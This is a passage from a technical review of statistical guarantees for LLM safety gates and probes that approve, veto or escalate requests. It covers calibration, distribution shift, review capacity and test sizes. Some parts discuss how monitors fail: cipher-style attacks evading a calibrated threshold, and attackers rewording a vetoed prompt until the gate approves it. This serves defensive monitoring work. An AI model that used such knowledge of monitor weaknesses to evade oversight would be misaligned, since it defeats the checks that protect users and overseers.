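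This calculation requires independent examples, a stronger condition than exchangeability. The calibration set must also contain harmful and benign requests in the same proportions as the traffic. A developer who cares mainly about missed harm can count only approvals to limit the share of approved requests that are harmful.

The division by K is easy to omit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves its guarantee for a fixed list of K thresholds, using δ/K for each. But the paper's algorithm tries every observed score as a threshold and uses the full δ each time, so the proof does not cover it.

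The developer can also avoid dividing δ among the thresholds by testing them from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure. The gate can then use an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the list passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ.

### Routing questions to a cheaper model

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to a gate that routes questions between two language models. Based on a numerical representation of each question, the gate sends the question either to Mixtral-8x7B or to GPT-4, which costs about 24.5 times as much. An error is a question sent to Mixtral that only GPT-4 would have answered correctly. Uddin and Bauer set δ at 10% and compared the bound with an ordinary threshold tuned on validation data.

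| | School mathematics, limit 30% | General knowledge, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to Mixtral with the bound | 36.7% | 90.3% |
| Errors among those | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Sent to Mixtral with a tuned threshold | 59.6% | 92.6% |
| Errors among those | 31.7% | 19.6% |

The bound kept the error rate within the limit on both tasks, while the tuned threshold exceeded it in mathematics. The guarantee's drawback was largest in mathematics, where the gate was weakest, with a ROC-AUC of only 0.578. Staying within the limit there meant sending far fewer questions to the cheap model.

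These results come from a single split of the data, and the search has the same gap as Dong and Shinnou's algorithm. The search picks the lowest observed threshold that passes, testing each one at the full δ. Uddin and Bauer justify this by checking that errors almost always fell as the threshold rose, but a check on the same kind of sample isn't a proof. They mention the stricter search that stops at the first failure as an alternative.

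The paper also gives a quick test of whether a limit is achievable. Applied to a safety gate, it compares the share of benign requests approved with the share of harmful ones approved. If harmful requests have a prevalence of π and at most a share α of approvals may be harmful, the ratio must be at least

π(1 − α) / ((1 − π)α)

With a prevalence of 1% and a limit of 0.1%, the gate has to approve benign requests at about ten times the rate it approves harmful ones. No calibration method can make up for a score that doesn't separate the classes this well.

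### Probes that predict a model's behaviour

Ashok and May (2025) describe the application closest to a safety probe in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. They trained linear probes on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B to predict what the model would eventually do before it had written anything. A probe gave a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold meant to ensure 90% accuracy. Otherwise, the model finished its answer.

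For over 83% of a mix of malicious and harmless prompts, a probe predicted whether the model would refuse, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. For questions that might have no answer, the probes made predictions on over 44% of one dataset and over 15% of another. Predicting whether the model would break a required data format was harder. The probe never passed its threshold on one of three datasets, and its accuracy on the others fell as low as 84%.

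The probes could also replace long written reasoning in classification tasks. If a probe predicted the model's final answer with enough confidence, the system returned that answer immediately. Across 27 datasets, this reduced computation by an average of 65%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%.

Ashok and May describe 90% accuracy on confident predictions as a provable guarantee, but their procedure doesn't support that claim. They chose the lowest threshold at which confident predictions on validation data were 90% accurate, without allowing for chance variation in that data. Standard conformal coverage wouldn't guarantee this accuracy either, because it applies to all inputs. A probe that decides 15% of inputs and leaves both labels open on the rest can have 90% coverage even if two thirds of its decisions are wrong.

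### Promising how often to answer

Conformal methods can also control how often a model abstains. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold so that a language model answers at least a chosen share of questions. The same rank argument applies, and it needs no labels because the developer can see whether the model answered. A safety team could use this method to avoid sending reviewers more requests than they can handle.

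To estimate how many of the given answers are correct, Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

correct share of answers given = (share of correct answers kept × overall accuracy) / share of questions answered

Suppose a model is right on 40% of questions. If it answers half of them and keeps 80% of its correct answers, then 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 64% of the answers it gives are correct. A better score raises this figure by keeping more of the correct answers while the model answers the same share of questions. Their score adjusts the model's confidence using changes in its internal representations from layer to layer. It averaged 75.0% across six datasets, the highest of the methods they compared.

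Xu and colleagues call their version of this formula a guarantee too, but it uses accuracy on the calibration set in place of the true accuracy, so with a small calibration set the result is better read as an estimate. The guarantee on how often the model answers does hold on average for any calibration set size, but it could hold even if every answer were wrong.

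## What happens to the guarantee when the traffic changes?

A conformal limit covers only requests drawn from the same source as the calibration examples, so it can fail without warning when the traffic changes. A gate built to approve at most 5% of harmful requests may approve far more once attackers try something new. Repairing the guarantee requires either an assumption about how the traffic changed or labels for new requests. Disagreement among seeds provides neither, though it could warn of some changes.

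### A new kind of attack

Suppose a gate approves requests that score below 0.12, and 5% of harmful requests do. Attackers then start writing in a cipher that the calibration set doesn't contain. Cipher attacks come to make up 20% of harmful requests, and 60% of them score below 0.12. Out of every 1,000 harmful requests, the gate now approves 40 of the 800 older attacks and 120 of the 200 cipher attacks, so the missed-harm rate rises from 5% to 16%.

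New harmful requests are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples, because a cipher attack has a 60% chance of falling in a score range that contains only 5% of older attacks. Calibrating on a million older attacks would not fix this, and neither would a seed ensemble if all its members give cipher attacks low scores.

Concept shift can push the missed-harm rate above the limit even if the requests stay the same. When a developer widens the definition of harm, as Anthropic did for biology questions, the probe has already learned to score the newly forbidden requests as benign. If those requests make up half of all harmful requests under the new rule, and the gate approves 60% of them and 5% of the rest, the missed-harm rate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%.

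### Thresholds moved to new conditions

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested how well such limits hold under new conditions. They used ensembles of four networks, trained from different seeds, to detect cars in LiDAR data (three-dimensional laser scans). The system rejected a detection if the networks disagreed too much about the car's position and size or, in a separate version, if their average confidence was too low. Patel and Jung set the thresholds with learn-then-test to limit the share of wrong detections among those accepted, averaged over frames. They then used the same thresholds at another distance, in other weather, or with an ensemble trained on another dataset.

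With a 1% limit, the clearest failure came from moving the disagreement threshold from the nuScenes dataset and its ensemble to the KITTI dataset and its ensemble. The system then exceeded the limit on all five random splits of the data. The KITTI networks disagreed less in general, so the old threshold was too permissive, even though disagreement separated right from wrong detections better on KITTI (ROC-AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.75 on nuScenes). With a threshold set for a looser limit of 10%, the system accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

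The system broke the 1% limit on some splits when the distance changed, but only the looser limits when the weather changed from clear to rain. Where a moved threshold met the 1% limit, the system accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, and in one case almost none.

These results treat every frame as independent, although neighbouring frames show the same cars. If the true error rate were just above α, n independent examples would all be free of errors with probability of about (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this below δ requires

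n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 1% limit and δ = 5%, that is 299 examples without an error. Patel and Jung used δ = 2.5% to confirm a threshold in the new conditions, which required 368. With each recording counted as one example, their test data had only 150 examples from nuScenes and 45 from KITTI, and five of 240 comparisons reached a conclusion. A safety team faces the same problem if its harmful examples are variants of a few jailbreaks. Three hundred prompts made from ten templates may provide little more evidence than ten independent examples.

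### Four repairs

| Repair | What it needs | What it promises | Can it handle concept shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight the calibration examples | Overlapping inputs, an unchanged labelling rule and accurate weights | The original limit | No |
| Allow for the distance between old and new data | A known maximum distance | A looser limit | Yes, if the distance reflects the new labels |
| Update the threshold after each outcome | Timely labels | The chosen error rate over a long run | Yes |
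| Calibrate again on live traffic | A labelled random sample with enough harmful requests | The original limit, until the traffic changes again | Yes |

Reweighting uses the density ratio, which is how common an input is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the old. Suppose stories made up 20% of harmful requests when the developer collected the calibration set and now make up 50%, with direct attacks making up the rest. Each story in the set then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each direct attack gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

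The weights of the 19 stories and 80 direct attacks sum to 97.5, and a new story brings the total to 100. Under a 5% limit, the gate may approve the new story only if its weight plus the weights of all calibration examples that score no higher is at most 5. If stories have the lowest scores in the calibration set, only one of them may score below the new story, so the approval threshold drops from the fifth-lowest calibration score to the second-lowest.

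In practice, the developer doesn't know which new requests are harmful, so they estimate the ratio from unlabelled traffic. This works only if the labelling rule hasn't changed. The ratio for all requests with given activations then also applies to the harmful ones, up to a constant that cancels out. The old and new inputs must also overlap. If the calibration set contains no cipher attacks, for example, reweighting can't account for them.

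The second repair accepts a weaker limit. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new harmful requests, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. Then

new missed-harm rate ≤ old missed-harm rate + d

In the cipher example, d is at most 20%, because 80% of harmful requests still come from the old distribution, so the bound is 25%. The actual rate was 16%. As Patel and Jung note, Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 how to bound the loss of a conformal guarantee this way when data are not exchangeable. A developer who knew that d was at most 3% could calibrate for 2% and still promise 5%. But d measures the distance between the old and new distributions of harmful requests, so estimating it takes labels or an assumption about what attackers will do.

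### When every weight is the same

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested reweighting on two small text classifiers and two larger language models trained to judge safety, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. None of the four is a probe, but the method used their internal representations, as it would for a probe. To estimate the density ratio, Leong trained a logistic regression to tell calibration prompts from new ones, converted its odds into weights, and kept the weights between 0.1 and 10.

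For three of the four classifiers, all 300 calibration prompts got the minimum weight of 0.1 on every shift tested, which has almost the same effect as not weighting them. The representations had 768 to 4,096 dimensions, so with only 300 calibration prompts the regression could separate old traffic from new perfectly, and it gave each prompt essentially no chance of coming from the new traffic.

Effective sample size, a common check, would not have caught the failure. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 300 weights of 0.1, it is 30²/3 = 300, the highest possible value, which is normally a good sign.

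Leong also split ordinary prompts at random into two groups, so there was no shift to find. On one of the small classifiers, the regression still told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it was trained on, but did no better than chance on others. Probes probably overfit in the same way, since they too are trained on few harmful examples in thousands of dimensions. But the number of dimensions isn't the whole explanation, because the other small classifier had just as many and its weights did not collapse.

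Reducing the representations to the 32 directions with the most variation raised coverage on a set of public jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 64 directions, the weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again, and with 128 they collapsed for both models.

Leong measured this gain on only one kind of shift. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the mix of labels changed along with the inputs. Reweighting by inputs isn't designed for that, and the improved coverage doesn't show that the guarantee was restored.

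### Learning from errors

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. For a limit of α on missed harm, the gate changes its approval threshold τ after each harmful request:

τ ← τ + γ(α − m)

Here m is 1 if the gate approved the request and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, each harmful request that the gate approves lowers the threshold by 0.0095, and each one it stops raises the threshold by 0.0005. The threshold therefore stays level when the gate approves one in 20 harmful requests.

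Adding up T updates gives

average missed-harm rate = α − (final τ − starting τ)/(γT)

If the threshold stays between 0 and 1, the average can differ from 5% by at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 harmful requests and one point after 10,000. This holds for any sequence of requests and labels, so it covers concept shift. But the gate can still do much worse than the long-run average for a while. If the threshold starts at 0.12 and every new attack scores 0.02, the gate approves 11 of them before the threshold falls far enough. That assumes each label arrives before the next attack. If labels take a day, the gate approves every such attack for a day.

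*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive thresholds for language models that answer questions, classify text or extract information. In a test of gradual change, the later part of each dataset served as the new traffic. Fixed thresholds exceeded the error limit in 15 of 25 settings, and adaptive thresholds exceeded it in 1. In a harder test, Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, with a limit of 10%. Fixed and adaptive thresholds each exceeded it in 14 of 16 runs, and the adaptive method did no better at any of seven step sizes.

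The second result may not be a fair test of adaptive methods. In the rule as printed, an error lowers the confidence the model needs to answer, so the model answers more often when it should answer less often. In eight of the 16 runs, the model still answered about 90% or more of the inputs, with average error rates between 43% and 73%. But even if the rule had moved the threshold in the right direction, the model would have had to abstain often.

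### The least a system must abstain

Suppose a system would have an error rate of μ if it decided every input, and it abstains on a share a of them. Errors among the inputs it decides add at most α(1 − a) to μ if it meets a limit of α. The inputs on which it abstains add at most a, even if it would have been wrong on all of them. Therefore

μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a

and solving for a gives

a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

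With an error rate of μ = 0.4 and a limit of α = 0.1, the system must abstain on at least a third of inputs. If it decided all of 900 inputs, it would get 360 wrong. If it abstains on 300 and would have been wrong on every one, 60 errors remain among 600 decisions, which is exactly 10%. With a real score, the system also sends some correct decisions to review, so it has to abstain more. If the score is unrelated to errors, the error rate stays at 40% however much the system abstains, so it can meet the limit only by abstaining on every input.

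A shift in traffic can sharply raise this minimum abstention rate. The largest model in Kotte's tests had an error rate of 24% when picking out names in news articles and 40% in social media posts. With a 10% limit on errors, that increase raises the minimum from 16% to 33%. Across the 16 runs on new datasets, error rates without abstention ranged from 40% to 84%, so every run required heavy abstention.

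The limit on missed harm also sets a minimum share of harmful requests that the gate must move from approval to review or veto. If a probe forced to decide would approve 40% of harmful requests and the limit is 10%, the gate must move at least 30% of them. The minimum would be a third if the gate sent all of these to review and reviewed requests didn't count in the total. Only a probe that misses less harm can lower this minimum, regardless of the choice of seeds or calibration method.

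### Labels from live traffic

In the same 16 runs, Kotte tried a monitor that learned the correct answer even when the model had abstained. It let the model answer only when the evidence showed that the error rate was within the limit, and the error rate never exceeded the limit. On easier data, the model could still answer 65% to 97% of inputs. Kotte proves that a monitor that learns the correct answer only when the model answers cannot guarantee the limit at every moment under arbitrary change.

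A safety gate usually has the opposite gap, because reviewers label the requests on which it abstains but nobody checks the ones it approves, which include all the missed harm. User feedback won't fill this gap. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, adjust a language model's threshold using only thumbs-up or thumbs-down responses to its answers. They prove that the number of errors beyond the limit grows at most with the square root of the number of questions, even if an adversary chooses the questions, so the bound on the average excess halves each time the number of questions quadruples. This guarantee is compatible with Kotte's result because it allows the error rate to exceed the limit for a time. But it assumes honest feedback, and an attacker who gets help with a weapon has no reason to report it.

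A developer can instead label a random sample of live requests, including approved ones. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses one part of such a sample to train an audit model, which estimates the chance that the old classifier is right on a given input. If a probe classifies a request as benign and the audit model estimates a 30% chance that this is right, the combined system treats the request as 70% likely to be harmful. The other part is used to calibrate the combined system.

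The coverage guarantee then applies to the live traffic until the next change, because the calibration examples and new requests come from the same source again. This holds whatever changed, including the labelling rule. Zhou and colleagues guarantee coverage over all requests together. A separate 5% limit on missed harm would require at least 19 harmful examples. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 190,000 labelled requests to contain that many.

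Labels can also reveal when an old guarantee has failed. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is within its limit. For a 5% limit on missed harm, the monitor could start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 2.9 after each harmful request the gate missed and by 0.9 after each one it stopped. At a true rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs.

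An alarm at 20 would go off after three misses in a row at the start. In the cipher example, with a missed-harm rate of 16%, it would go off after around 40 labelled harmful requests on average. The method works for changes in inputs, labels or both, but it only detects the failure and doesn't correct the threshold.

### Alarms without labels

Leong also tested an alarm that needs no labels once it is running. It compares a classifier's most recent scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. For each possible score, it calculates the share of each group that falls below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). Leong combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths (100 or 200 scores) and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs. The seeds varied the stream of prompts, not the training of the classifiers. Each run began with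 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, prompts that mixed languages or public jailbreaks.

In 694 runs (86.8%), the alarm went off after the shift and stayed silent on a matching stream without one. The other 106 runs had false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream. No shift went undetected. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts, but this varied widely by classifier and shift. Averaged over both windows, the delay was 24 prompts for one small classifier facing public jailbreaks and 94 for Llama Guard facing mixed languages.

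Most real attacks would be much harder to detect, because these streams changed from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. In a simulation where shifted prompts made up a constant share of traffic, that share had to be at least 20% for the alarm to detect the change 80% of the time. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, even a completely new kind of attack would hardly change the overall distribution of scores.

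More varied harmless traffic also raised one classifier's false-alarm rate, from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of ordinary prompts, code, creative writing and longer conversations. Setting the threshold on the same kind of mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

### Seed disagreement as the alarm

A developer could use the same kind of alarm to monitor the spread among five probes' scores instead of the scores themselves. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on safety probes. The alarm might detect a surge of requests in an unfamiliar format, but it would never go off if the probes were linear and had all converged to the same solution.

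An alarm based on disagreement among probes would not detect a change in policy. Each probe's score depends only on the activations, so if the same kinds of requests keep arriving, the disagreement has the same distribution before and after the change. An alarm based on the scores or the activations would miss the change for the same reason. A disagreement alarm would also miss rare attacks, because it is computed over a whole window of traffic.

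Disagreement can even fall when errors rise, as it did among the robot predictors on the slippery floor. Patel and Jung's networks also disagreed less on KITTI, where the old threshold failed, although those were separately trained ensembles. The alarm would therefore have to react to falls in disagreement as well as rises. It would still miss attacks on which the probes disagree about as much as on ordinary requests.

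An alarm could also monitor the activations directly, without an ensemble. In a smaller set of 120 runs, Leong compared the internal representations of recent and earlier prompts and detected the change every time. These were the same abrupt changes from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, so the result is little evidence about rare attacks. It is still a baseline that an alarm based on probe disagreement would have to beat.

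Disagreement may be more useful as an input to an audit. Zhou and colleagues list it among the signals an audit model can use, alongside the classifier's confidence and the distance from the training data. The audit model can learn from the labelled sample whether disagreement predicts the old probe's errors on the new traffic, and the coverage guarantee holds even if disagreement doesn't predict them.

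## What must be guaranteed before an approval, and before a veto?

An approval needs a limit on the share of harmful requests that the gate lets through, and a veto needs a separate limit on the share of benign requests that it blocks. When the gate abstains, it needs a reviewer with enough time and a known error rate. When harm is rare, a limit on the gate's overall error rate guarantees none of these. Agreement among probes doesn't guarantee them either, because the developer still has to measure, separately for harmful and benign requests, how often a unanimous verdict is wrong.

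### Rare harm

As noted earlier, a gate that approves everything is 99.99% accurate if one request in 10,000 is harmful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give a formula for how little overall coverage promises. If prediction sets contain the correct label for at least 1 − α of all cases, and the rare class has prevalence π, then

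coverage of the rare class ≥ 1 − α/π

With 95% overall coverage (α = 5%), this lower bound on coverage of harmful requests is 90% when half of all requests are harmful, but zero when 5% or fewer are. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, overall coverage would have to be 99.9995% to guarantee 95% coverage of harmful requests.

Now suppose a gate has a missed-harm rate of 5% and a false-veto rate of 1%, and for simplicity never abstains. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the gate approves 5 and vetoes 95 of them. It also vetoes 9,999 benign requests. About 5 in a million approvals are then harmful, but only 0.9% of vetoes are correct. The same two error rates give very different results at other prevalences:

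| Harmful requests | Harmful per million approvals | Share of vetoes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4,370 | 89% |
| 1% | 510 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 51 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.9% |

The first row uses the figure that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives for malicious queries of all kinds. Requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably much rarer.

Published test results can hide this problem because test sets usually contain a high proportion of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at 11 evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector they tested themselves had a ROC-AUC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks, and only 0.4% if 0.1% were.

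A low share of correct vetoes may be acceptable if a veto is only a minor inconvenience to the user. The rate of 5 harmful approvals per million is also less impressive given that only 100 per million would get through without a gate.

### An audit of released patients

Li and colleagues show how a system can keep its overall coverage while its approvals become dangerous. They studied a medical version of the three-action gate, which releases a patient without review, flags the patient as urgent, or sends the patient to ordinary review. A model trained on one group of lung-cancer patients predicted whether each of 123 patients from another group would die within two years, and 28 of them had died. The target for overall coverage was 90%.

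Deaths were less common in the new group. Li and colleagues therefore shifted all the scores by a constant on the logit scale to match the share of deaths in a labelled sample. They fitted this correction, set the thresholds and tested the result, using different patients for each step, and repeated the process for 200 random splits.

| Rule | Patients sent to review | Deaths among released patients, as a share of all deaths |
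|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original scores | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction cut reviews by more than half, and overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system now released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Survivors made up most of the calibration set, so they largely determined the single threshold. At this death rate, 90% overall coverage guarantees only about 56% coverage of the patients who died.

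Separate thresholds nearly eliminated these releases by sending almost everyone to review. A 10% limit requires at least nine deaths in the calibration set, and the sets of 31 patients contained 7.1 on average. Li and colleagues attribute the heavy review load to this shortage, but it can't be the only cause. With 61 calibration patients, only 1% of splits had too few deaths, yet the system still sent 85% of patients to review, probably because the score didn't separate the two outcomes well enough.

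The exact figures are uncertain because every split reused the same 123 patients, and the 39% had a standard deviation of 21.5 percentage points across splits. The correction also isn't always the cause. With or without it, a second model, based on features of the patients' scans, released about 41% of the patients who died.

Li and colleagues count flagged patients as reviewed because a doctor still sees them. A safety gate's veto gets no such review unless the user can appeal, so vetoes need their own error limit.

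### Putting one error first

Neyman–Pearson classification is the standard approach when one kind of error matters more. The developer limits how often the more serious error can occur, then makes the other as rare as possible within that limit. For an approval, the more serious error is failing to detect harm.

The developer needs high confidence that the deployed gate meets the limit. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested the obvious method, choosing a threshold whose observed error rate is at most 5%, on 1,000 simulated datasets. The true error rate exceeded 5% in about half of them. The paper's alternative sets a stricter threshold, using the same calculation that allowed a gate with 99 harmful examples to approve only below the second-lowest of their scores.

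One example, predicting state-led mass killings, has about the same imbalance as a safety problem. Only 60 of its 6,365 observations of countries came before the start of a mass killing, so a model that never predicted one would be right 99% of the time. With the best of three methods, it was possible to limit the false-alarm rate to 40% and missed killings to about 20%, at 90% confidence. The guarantee makes the limit on missed killings reliable, but the number of false alarms needed to meet it depends on the score.

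A monitor that can only approve or veto lets a developer set only one of its two error rates. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single threshold to detect wrong answers to mathematics problems. When they set a low limit on missed errors, the false-alarm rate was high, especially for a model that solved 90% of the problems. If the monitor can also send requests to review, a developer can limit both error rates and minimise the share of requests reviewed. That share then measures how good the monitor's score is.

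### The number of clean tests

The formula that required 299 error-free examples for a 1% limit can also be solved for the limit itself. If a gate stops all of n independent harmful test requests, the 95% upper limit on its missed-harm rate is given by

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate requires 2,995 tests with no misses. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of tests gives about the same limit. Doctors use this "rule of three" to estimate the risk of complications that no patient in a trial has had. A 1% limit requires 299 tests with no misses, or 473 with one miss.

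The formula gives a one-sided limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval for the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. With that interval, 299 clean tests give an upper limit of 1.2%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the one-sided formula to public safety benchmarks. If a test finds no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of this size would still find no failures 59% of the time.

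An approval needs such a limit for each kind of harm that matters, because a pooled test with few cyberattacks can't show that the gate stops cyberattacks. But 95% confidence in each limit doesn't give 95% confidence in all of them together, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out. Ten independent limits, each with exactly 95% confidence, have only a 60% chance of all holding. To be 95% confident in all ten, the developer can set each at 99.5%. A 1% limit then takes 528 clean tests for each kind of harm, or 5,280 in total.

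These tests also have to resemble the attacks the gate will face. If one in 10,000 requests is harmful, a random sample of live traffic would need about three million requests to contain 299 harmful ones, so most developers will write or collect attacks instead. The limit then applies only to attacks like those in the collection. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. But most of those queries were ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

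### Ten wordings of one attack

Many safety benchmarks contain several versions of the same attack. *BioDisclose* (2026) has 480 biomedical safety prompts from 24 scenarios, and its statistical analysis treats the prompts as 24 observations. A gate that stops one wording of an attack will probably also stop a close paraphrase.

Suppose a developer writes 30 attacks in ten wordings each, and the gate stops all 300. Let ρ be the correlation between misses on two wordings of the same attack. The beta-binomial model, used earlier for probes that make the same mistakes, gives these 95% upper limits on the missed-harm rate:

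| Correlation ρ between wordings | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% |

Correlations can be high in practice. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, questions derived from the same rule had an average correlation of about 0.9. With around 45 questions per rule, this reduced the effective number of questions about 40-fold, to roughly 130.

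A test with no misses can't be used to estimate the correlation ρ. The safe choice is the last row, which counts each attack once. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead discounts attacks according to how many components they share. That is less drastic, but using it for a gate would mean assuming that attacks with similar components get similar verdicts.

Adding seeds doesn't add tests. Running five probes on 60 attacks produces 300 verdicts but still tests only 60 attacks. By Kaur's count, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last response, has run only one independent trial.

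### From a rate to a number of attacks

A limit on the missed-harm rate doesn't limit the amount of harm, which grows with traffic:

expected missed attacks = number of requests × prevalence × missed-harm rate

If a service receives a million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, it receives 36,500 harmful requests a year. At a missed-harm rate of 5%, the gate approves about 1,825 of them, and at 0.1% it approves about 37. To expect no more than one a year, the developer needs a rate of at most 0.0027%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 109,000 independent tests with no misses.

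Testing is therefore unlikely to be enough for the rarest and most serious harms. Kaur reaches the same conclusion about benchmarks and argues that other kinds of evidence are then needed.

A limit on the chance of failure per request is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found much higher success rates when the same prompts were sent to a model 100 times instead of once, and concluded that guarantees should count the cumulative chance of failure. A gate gives nearly the same verdict each time it sees the same prompt, so the attacker has to change the wording. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of approval, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one approval. The chance is lower if the verdicts on different wordings are correlated, but an attacker who learns from each veto can raise it.

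To keep the chance that any of 100 independent attempts succeeds below 5%, the gate would need a missed-harm rate of about 0.05%. Demonstrating that rate would take about 5,800 tests without a miss.

### The price of a veto

The limit on false vetoes should come from how often the developer is willing to block people wrongly. If that is 100 times per million benign requests, the limit is 0.01%, and showing that the limit is met takes about 30,000 tests on benign requests with no false vetoes. This is much easier than running 30,000 tests on harmful requests because benign requests are plentiful.

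A detector's false-alarm rate depends on which benign requests it is tested on. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A limit on the average rate can still allow a high rate for one group, so biologists and security researchers need their own limit.

An appeal can make a false veto less harmful. Suppose a false veto does 10 units of harm to a user if it stands and 1 unit if a quick appeal reverses it. If 60% of wrongly blocked users appeal successfully, the average harm is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 units. The developer could then accept about twice as many false vetoes for the same total harm to users. But at a 1% false-veto rate, the successful appeals would add about 6,000 reviews per million requests.

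Calibrating the email filter only on legitimate messages limits how many of them it blocks, but not how much spam it lets through. Likewise, limiting false vetoes does not make approvals safe, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) also points out.

### A reviewer with known errors

Abstaining only postpones an error if the reviewer then makes the same mistake. In the earlier invented example with 10,000 requests, the gate approved 5 of the 100 harmful requests, vetoed 37 and sent 58 to review. If the reviewer approves a tenth of those 58, the system approves 10.8% of harmful requests, more than twice the 5% approved by the gate alone. To keep the total at 8%, the reviewer can approve at most about 5% of the harmful requests it receives.

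The developer has to measure this error rate on requests that the gate sends to review. These are likely to be harder than average, so a general benchmark could overstate a reviewer's accuracy on them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a 2026 framework, offers a way to cover both stages with one guarantee. A language model judges answers, and uncertain cases go to a second evaluation mode. Calibrating the two thresholds together limits the error rate among accepted verdicts from both modes combined.

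Safety also requires enough capacity to review escalated requests. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic during its month of shadow testing. At that rate, a million requests would produce 55,000 reviews, or more than 900 hours of work at one minute each. Most reviewers will therefore have to be other models.

The developer also needs a rule for handling requests when the review queue is full. In the same invented example, suppose a random tenth of the queue gets no review. Approving those requests raises the missed-harm rate from 5% to 10.8%, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes on the rest. Vetoing them instead raises the false-veto rate from 1% to about 4.5%. The developer can meet both limits only by reserving enough review capacity or leaving some margin under one of the limits.

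### Choosing by cost

If the developer knew the probability h that a particular request is harmful, it could choose among the three actions by comparing their expected losses. Let M be the loss from a missed attack, V the loss from a false veto, and R the loss from a review, including the delay. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the reviewer misses, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer never blocks a benign request.

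- Approving costs hM on average.
- Vetoing costs (1 − h)V.
- Abstaining costs R + hrM.

The gate should take the cheapest action. With M = 10,000, V = 10 and R = 1, the thresholds on h are:

| | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | below 0.010% | below 0.011% |
| Send to review | 0.010% to 90% | 0.011% to 0.89% |
| Veto | above 90% | above 0.89% |

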